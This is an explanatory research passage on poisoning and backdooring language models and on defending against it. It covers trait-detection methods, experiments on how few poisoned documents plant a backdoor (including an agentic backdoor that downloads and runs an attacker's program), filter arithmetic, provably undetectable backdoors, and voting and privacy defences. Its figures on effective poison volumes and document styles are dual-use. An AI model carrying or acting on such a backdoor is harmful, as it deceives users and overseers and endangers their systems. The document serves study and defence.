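3. It builds a prompt one sentence at a time, keeping the candidates that give the lowest loss.

SALVE recovered 20 prompts from number lists written by teacher models that each preferred one of four animals, and 18 of those prompts named the right animal. The average loss was 0.523 without a prompt, 0.437 with SALVE's prompts and 0.410 with the true ones. Prompts found by seven other search methods never named the right animal, and those from an earlier version of the same idea did so in 7 of 20 cases.

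SALVE also found the animal in data that had almost no effect on students. The trait was in that data, but the training method didn't transfer it to the students, so another developer's model might still acquire it from the same data. When Hu and colleagues diluted the data with unrelated numbers, SALVE kept finding the trait until about the level of dilution at which the data stopped changing the student.

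It was much less reliable when the teacher had been steered, possibly because a few sentences can't express everything a change inside the model can do. The company would probably face that harder case, since a compromised teacher's trait would be in its weights.

### How STIFLE works

Egan and colleagues state that all earlier defences require knowing the trait. SALVE is a counterexample as far as detection goes, and so is the comparison of activations that revealed a subliminally learned preference for cats. Their own method, STIFLE, from October 2026, goes further because it can also remove the trait. Unlike TRACE, it needs no reference models trained on a known harm. It assumes that a trait changes the weights in much the same way whatever the teacher writes about, while useful skills vary from task to task:

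1. Have the suspect teacher write several datasets for different tasks.
2. Fine-tune the same base model separately on each dataset, and subtract the base model's weights from each result.
3. Average the weight changes. Whatever is peculiar to one task mostly cancels out.
4. Measure how much the changes vary between datasets in each direction, and divide the average by that variance. Consistent directions become larger and variable ones smaller.
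5. Scale the result to length 1. This is the estimated trait direction, û.
6. Change the model by a large amount along û and read its answers to find out what the trait is, or subtract the right amount to remove it.

In symbols, û is proportional to S⁻¹Δ̄, where Δ̄ is the average weight change and S is the covariance matrix of the changes.

Suppose there are only two directions, one for the trait and one for useful skill, and four datasets:

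| | Trait | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Change from dataset 1 | 1.1 | 2 |
| Change from dataset 2 | 0.9 | 2 |
| Change from dataset 3 | 1.1 | 6 |
| Change from dataset 4 | 0.9 | 6 |
| Average | 1 | 4 |
| Variance | 0.01 | 4 |
| Average divided by variance | **100** | **1** |

The average, (1, 4), points mostly towards skill. The division gives (100, 1), or about (1, 0.01) when scaled to length 1, which points almost entirely towards the trait. A defender doesn't know beforehand which direction is skill and which is the trait, so the real method uses the whole covariance matrix. In this example the two directions vary independently, so dividing each one separately gives the same result.

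To remove the trait from a weight change Δ, STIFLE replaces it with

Δ − α(Δ·û)û

where α sets the strength. For a fifth dataset with a change of (1, 5), Δ·û is about 1.05. With α = 1, the result is (−0.05, 4.99), so the trait is almost gone and the skill is nearly unchanged.

Egan and colleagues also prove a limit on the error, which is the share of û that points away from the trait. They define a direction's inconsistency as its variance divided by the square of its average, which here gives 0.01 for the trait and 0.25 for skill. If their assumptions hold, the error is at most about the square of the trait's inconsistency divided by skill's. In this example the limit is 0.04², or 0.16%, and the actual error is 0.01%.

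### What STIFLE achieved

The experiments used ten tasks and nine animals. In six tasks, the teacher continued lists of numbers, names, colours, chemical elements, musical instruments or minerals. The other four were coding, maths problems, common-sense questions and summaries of news articles. For each task and animal, Egan and colleagues trained a rank-8 LoRA add-on for Qwen2.5-7B on up to 10,000 examples. The strength of transfer varied. For example, summaries passed on a preference for whales almost every time, but no preference for giraffes.

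They then estimated the trait direction from nine tasks and used it to edit the add-on for the tenth. For owls and butterflies, on each of the five tasks in the paper's main results, some α of at most 1 removed the preference while the model still did the task well. This is a fair test of whether the direction carries over to a new task, although they chose the best α after measuring the preference. They didn't compare STIFLE with simply subtracting part of the average change in the main experiments, so it's unclear how much dividing by variance contributed.

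Larger values of α are meant to reveal an unknown trait. With α between about 1 and 5, the preference came back and task performance fell sharply. Between about 5 and 8, the model mentioned the animal even when answering unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France, and at higher values it produced nonsense.

This is odd, because by the formula any α above 1 reverses the trait. With α = 10, the change in the example becomes about (−9.5, 4.9). LoRA's structure may explain this, because a LoRA add-on stores each weight change as the product of two smaller matrices. The vectors in these experiments have about 20 million entries, which matches the size of those matrices and not the model's 7 billion weights. Reversing the trait in both matrices can leave their product unchanged, just as (−2) × (−3) equals 2 × 3. If that is the reason, the edit works as the theory describes only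 for small changes, and the method for revealing traits may depend on LoRA.

### Testing the assumptions

STIFLE requires every dataset to come from a teacher with the same trait. Suppose only datasets 1 and 3 in the example come from a teacher with the trait, so their trait values are 1 and the other two are 0. The trait values then have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, and the estimated direction becomes proportional to (2, 1). Removing this direction from the fifth dataset with α = 1 turns (1, 5) into (−1.8, 3.6), which overcorrects the trait and removes more than a quarter of the skill. The company could make the same mistake if the teacher changed between months and the company combined those months' datasets without checking the generation records.

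Egan and colleagues acknowledge that STIFLE always returns some direction, even if there is no trait. With few datasets, the direction will also look consistent. If two weight changes are drawn as points on a sheet of paper, the direction at right angles to the line through them has exactly the same overlap with both. Likewise, nine unrelated changes with 20 million entries each always share a direction along which they agree perfectly. STIFLE adds a small constant to the variances to avoid dividing by zero, but agreement between the datasets is still not evidence of a trait. The evidence has to come from the model's outputs after the edit. The main experiments don't run STIFLE on datasets from a clean teacher, which would have shown how often it raises a false alarm.

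All the students must start from the same weights, or the subtraction and averaging are meaningless. The company can easily arrange this, but it has to train about ten students for each audit. The teacher's trait must also transfer to the base model the students start from. All the published tests used one base model.

**The trait should be unrelated to the tasks.** A preference for owls doesn't help an assistant summarise the news, but advice to switch off logging belongs to one of the assistant's own subjects. If datasets with more security questions strengthened both the assistant's security knowledge and the bad advice, STIFLE would mix the two up. STIFLE might also find a harmless habit instead of the trait. For example, if the teacher always writes short answers, every dataset teaches brevity just as consistently as the trait. Using very different tasks helps separate the trait from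 task knowledge, but not from habits like this.

Egan and colleagues left the study of backdoors for future work. They gave the teacher the same instructions for every task, which makes a trait about as consistent as it can be. A teacher with the "quarterly audit" backdoor would behave normally on all ten tasks unless that phrase appeared, and nobody has yet shown whether STIFLE would detect anything in the resulting weight changes.

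## How little poison is enough, and what detection cannot guarantee

Openly poisoned text is easier for a filter to recognise than data that carries a trait through subliminal learning. But if a few hundred documents are enough to plant a backdoor, the filter has to catch nearly every poisoned document.

### The 250-document experiment

Earlier research usually assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of a model's training data, such as 0.1%. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this by pre-training 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each model's training text included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. A poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger word and 400 to 900 random tokens. A backdoored model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text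 otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and only 0.00016% of the largest model's. Halving or doubling the clean text for the two smaller sizes also made little difference.

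One likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so more of it does little to correct the behaviour. Souly and colleagues also suspect that a model must train on poison in a certain number of steps to learn the attack. When they put more poisoned examples into each batch, the attack needed more poisoned examples in total.

They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They taught Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and fitted this formula to the results:

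success rate ≈ 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*β*)

Here *n* is the dataset size and *β* is the number of poisoned examples. With 30 poisoned examples, the formula gives 80% for a dataset of 1,000 and 76% for one of 100,000. Other formulas might fit equally well, but dataset size also mattered little in the measurements themselves. With GPT-3.5 Turbo and a backdoor that switched the answer to German, 50 to 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80%, again for datasets of 1,000 to 100,000.

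*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar number. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples (2%) in a dataset of 24,500 gave a success rate above 90%.

An insider at the software company may therefore need far fewer than the 500 poisoned pairs in the earlier examples. If 90 are enough, the poisoned pairs could be just 0.18% of July's 50,000, and a random sample of 300 pairs would have only a 42% chance of including at least one.

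### More harmful behaviour and later training

Souly and colleagues didn't test pre-training poison on models above 13 billion parameters or on complex behaviours, and they didn't put the gibberish backdoor through realistic post-training. In a related test, they took models that had the German backdoor and trained them to answer German questions in English. This nearly removed the backdoor from a 6.9-billion-parameter model, and 50 to 100 examples greatly weakened it in GPT-3.5 Turbo.

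In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous backdoor, which makes an AI agent download and run an attacker's program on the user's computer. They pre-trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then turned them into agents using only clean data. With 250 poisoned documents, they tested five combinations of model and trigger, one run each, and the backdoor never fired.

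These documents averaged about 200 tokens, compared with 1,680 in Souly's study, so the comparison is not quite fair. But 2,500 of them contain slightly more poisoned text than Souly's 250, and they barely worked. The table shows single runs with a rare string as the trigger.

| Model | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Share of tokens | Prompts on which the backdoor fired at least once in 32 tries |
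|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 100 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% |

Single runs can't settle whether the number of documents alone decides the outcome. If it did, the three runs with 50,000 documents should have given similar results. However, even three 4-billion-parameter models trained the same way at a 0.1% rate ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%.

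At a 0.1% poisoning rate, the backdoor worked much better when the trigger was any file path containing "anthropic". It fired at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts for the largest model, and on 13.1% for the smallest. The most effective documents stated the rule in ordinary prose, for example in a note about a software fix, rather than showing an agent obeying the trigger.

Whether later training removes a backdoor seems to depend on what that training teaches. In Hu's experiment, preference training (which teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones) lowered the backdoor's success rate only from 92.0% to 91.3%. In *Sequential Data Poisoning*, clean preference training disabled the backdoor. Both used the same public dataset of safety examples, but the second backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, which that dataset trains models to refuse. The dataset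 probably contained little that would discourage the download command in Hu's backdoor. A company that doesn't know what a backdoor does can't choose training examples to counter it.

Larger models can retain less of the poison than smaller ones. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) measured a slight preference for one named entity over another, planted through fake public discussions. Models with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect after fine-tuning, while those with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. A general preference may be easier to overwrite than a response to a rare trigger.

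Adding clean data can make poison stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a model trained only on poisoned examples answered in German at most 2.0% of the time. When 50,000 poisoned examples made up about 5% of the data and the rest were clean lists of numbers, the average rate rose to 84.0%. Training on mostly poisoned data was close to unstable in these runs, which may explain part of the difference. Adding general instruction data weakened the effect, so the result doesn't apply to every kind of clean data. Still, it suggests that filtering out most of the poison could sometimes leave a dataset that poisons the model more effectively.

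Ordinary quality tests are unlikely to reveal such small amounts of poison. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) found that the overall loss of quality on clean text scales as a power of the *share* of corrupted data, so a few hundred documents in a huge corpus do almost no general damage. Hu's poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

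### A filter that catches 99.9% of the poison

Banerjee and Aarne use the 250-document result to show how accurate a filter would have to be. They imagine a model with 5 trillion parameters and a training corpus of 100 trillion tokens. They take 250 documents of 1,150 tokens each as enough to plant a backdoor, which comes to about 287,500 tokens. If a filter removes 99.9% of poisoned text, the attacker has to plant

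287,500 / 0.001 = 287.5 million tokens

or 0.00029% of the corpus. A filter that removes 99% lowers this to about 29 million tokens. With Souly's own average of 1,680 tokens per document, the first figure would be 420 million, which doesn't change the conclusion much.

The calculation assumes that each document independently has a 1-in-1,000 chance of getting past the filter. Planting 250,000 documents would then get 250 through on average, but the attacker would fall short of 250 about half the time. Planting 277,000 gives a 95% chance of success. But documents written by one attacker tend to resemble each other, so a filter may catch all of them or none. An attacker who can test documents against the filter may need to plant only 250. Banerjee and Aarne add that Phantom Transfer's poisoned data got past a language model that had been told exactly how the attack worked and what it was meant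 to do.

The calculation also assumes that a result from models of up to 13 billion parameters holds for one about 385 times larger, and for a behaviour worse than gibberish. The table compares it with two ways of extending Hu's experiment, in which 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus was poisoned:

| What the attack needs | Poison that must get past the filter | Poison the attacker must plant |
|---|---|---|
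| 250 documents, as in Banerjee and Aarne's example | 287,500 tokens | 287.5 million tokens |
| The same amount of poison as in Hu's experiment | 100 million tokens | 100 billion tokens, or 0.1% of the corpus |
| The same share of poison as in Hu's experiment | 100 billion tokens | 100 trillion tokens, as much as the whole corpus |

The first attack looks feasible for a determined group, but the last is hopeless. A 99.9% filter is therefore far too weak if harmful behaviour in very large models depends on the number of poisoned documents, and more than good enough if it depends on their share. No experiment has settled which of these matters.

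For July's much smaller dataset, the same arithmetic favours the company. If a backdoor needs 90 pairs and each one independently has a 1-in-1,000 chance of passing the filter, an insider would have to add 90,000 pairs, more than the teacher generates in total. Even if the filter caught only 95%, the insider would have to add 1,800. The company loses this advantage if the insider can test pairs against the filter first.

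Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that their example leaves out false positives. If the filter also rejects 1% of clean text, it discards a trillion tokens, and only about one in 3,500 of the rejected tokens is poisoned. As with alarms about updates, most of what the filter flags is harmless, and nobody can check it all by hand. The discarded text is also unlikely to be random. A filter for dangerous security advice will probably reject a lot of good security advice, which the company's assistant needs to learn. Making the filter stricter, so that it catches 99.9% of the poison instead of 99%, usually makes it reject more clean text too.

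### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some backdoors are impossible to detect in practice, however good the detector is. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays another firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm can plant a backdoor in the model, and the bank can't tell this model from one without a backdoor. Using a secret key, the firm can then get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested.

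They prove this for two levels of access. A test is "efficient" here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

| Kind of model | What the bank can examine | Assumption behind the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | Only the model's answers | Nobody can forge digital signatures |
| Classifiers built on random Fourier features, which pass the input through random functions and then train a simple model on the results | The weights and the training data | Certain problems about high-dimensional grids, called lattices, are hard |
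| Networks with one hidden layer of random features | The weights and the training data | It is hard to find a fully connected group hidden in a random network |

For the first kind, the bank can't find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. Someone who has seen altered applications still can't make a new one without the key. For the other two, no efficient test can do noticeably better than guessing, even if the bank also sees the random numbers used in training.

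If the cryptographic assumptions hold, the proofs rule out a method that would detect every backdoor in every kind of model. But they don't cover language models whose weights the defender can read. The first result covers any classifier, but its backdoor isn't hidden from someone who inspects the weights. The other two cover much simpler models than July's assistant.

They also don't rule out checks on the training process. In the second and third cases, the firm follows the prescribed training program on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. An auditor who repeats the training with the firm's random numbers will get the same backdoored model, so the check will pass. If the bank supplies the random numbers and verifies the training, the firm has nothing left to tamper with. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest this remedy, but point out that it only helps a customer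 who knows what the training program should be. A bank that also relies on the firm's expertise can't check the process so easily.

### When the attacker controls only the data

An outsider who plants text on the web or an insider who adds pairs to July's dataset doesn't choose the weights or the random numbers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that such an attacker can't protect a backdoor in the same way.

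Suppose a secret rule decides which inputs are triggers, and the attacker teaches the model this rule with 1,000 examples labelled "trigger" or "not a trigger". A defender with 1,000 labelled examples of the same kind can run the same training procedure and learn the rule too. The attacker therefore cannot use this method to teach a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn from such examples.

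Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers, each below 1,024. In the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. In the hard rule, whether a list was a trigger depended on a secretly weighted sum of all 16 numbers. The table shows the accuracy on new lists after training with 10,000 trigger examples, where guessing would give 50%.

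| Rule | Attacker's model | Defender's reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86% to 94% | 85% to 93% |
| Secret weighted sum | 50% to 51% | 48% to 51% |

In the hard case, the attacker's models memorised many of their training examples but couldn't recognise new triggers.

This doesn't make poisoning easy to detect. The defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, and usually has none until someone has used the backdoor. Kaneko also tried a search tool that generates likely triggers from the model itself. With it, the defender could reconstruct rules that required up to eight words to appear together, but the tool had been given the exact reply the backdoor produced. The proof also requires access to the weights and assumes that the attacker put information about the rule only into the labels. It doesn't cover poisoned inputs optimised with a secret key.

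So for ordinary poisoning, there is neither a proof that detection is impossible nor a guarantee that it will work. If several customers reported bad advice about logging, the company could use their conversations to work out the rule behind "quarterly audit", but Kaneko's result gives it little help before the first report.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, show that defenders can sometimes remove or weaken a backdoor that nobody can detect. Their techniques need only the model's answers. They draw on random self-reducibility, which means working out the answer to one question from the answers to other, randomly chosen questions.

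Suppose a model should multiply a number by 3 and give the remainder after dividing by 97, but a backdoor makes it output 0 when the input is 12. To get the right answer for 12 without entering 12, the user picks a random number, say 50, and enters 50 and 50 + 12 = 62. The model outputs 53 and 89, and the difference is 36, which is 3 × 12. If the user picks at random from 0 to 96, one of the two inputs triggers the backdoor only 2 times in 97. The user can also repeat this with other random numbers and take the most common answer.

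This works because the correct answers follow a pattern that connects different questions. Whether such a defence is possible depends on the correct answers, not on how the attacker built the model. Advice about software has no comparable pattern, so the company can't combine answers to two random questions into an answer about logging.

The 2022 paper considers two simpler remedies. One is to train the model a little more, but the backdoors based on digital signatures can survive this. The other is to add random noise to every input, which can destroy a trigger made of tiny changes. But the defender has to know roughly how large those changes are, and an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can use larger ones. Too much noise also makes the model useless on ordinary inputs.

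### Limiting what a given number of records can do

A certified defence guarantees that a given number of poisoned records can't change a model's answer, without trying to detect those records. One such defence splits the dataset into groups, trains a separate model on each, and takes a vote among the models. A record's contents alone determine its group, so each added record can affect only one model.

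Suppose 101 models vote on whether a piece of advice is safe, and 80 vote yes and 21 vote no. Each poisoned record can turn at most one yes into a no. After 29 such changes the vote is 51 to 50 and the answer is still yes, but a thirtieth would make it no. In general, *r* added records cannot change the answer if the winning margin is larger than 2*r*.

The guarantee holds however clever the attacker is, but it greatly reduces accuracy because each model learns from so little data. To withstand 250 poisoned documents, a developer needs at least 501 models that all agree. If the developer split the 260 billion tokens used to train Souly's largest model among them, each would get about 519 million. At the same ratio of tokens to parameters, that is enough to train a model with only 26 million parameters.

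Fine-tuning is more manageable. To withstand 90 poisoned pairs, the company would need at least 181 versions of the assistant, each fine-tuned on about 276 pairs. It would have to run all of them for every answer, and they would rarely all agree. Voting also works better for a choice between a few options than for a paragraph that each version words differently. If all the versions start from the same pre-trained model, the guarantee doesn't cover a backdoor in that model.

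Differential privacy also limits how much poisoned records can change a model's answers. One record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, so *k* records can change it by a factor of at most e^(*k*ε). With ε = 0.01, 90 poisoned pairs can raise the probability of a bad answer by a factor of at most e^0.9, or about 2.5, so a 1% chance becomes at most 2.5%. With ε = 1, the factor is e^90, which is too large to be a useful limit. A small ε requires more noise, which makes the model learn less from the honest pairs. Practical training methods also usually allow a small chance that the limit fails, and this chance grows with the number of poisoned records.
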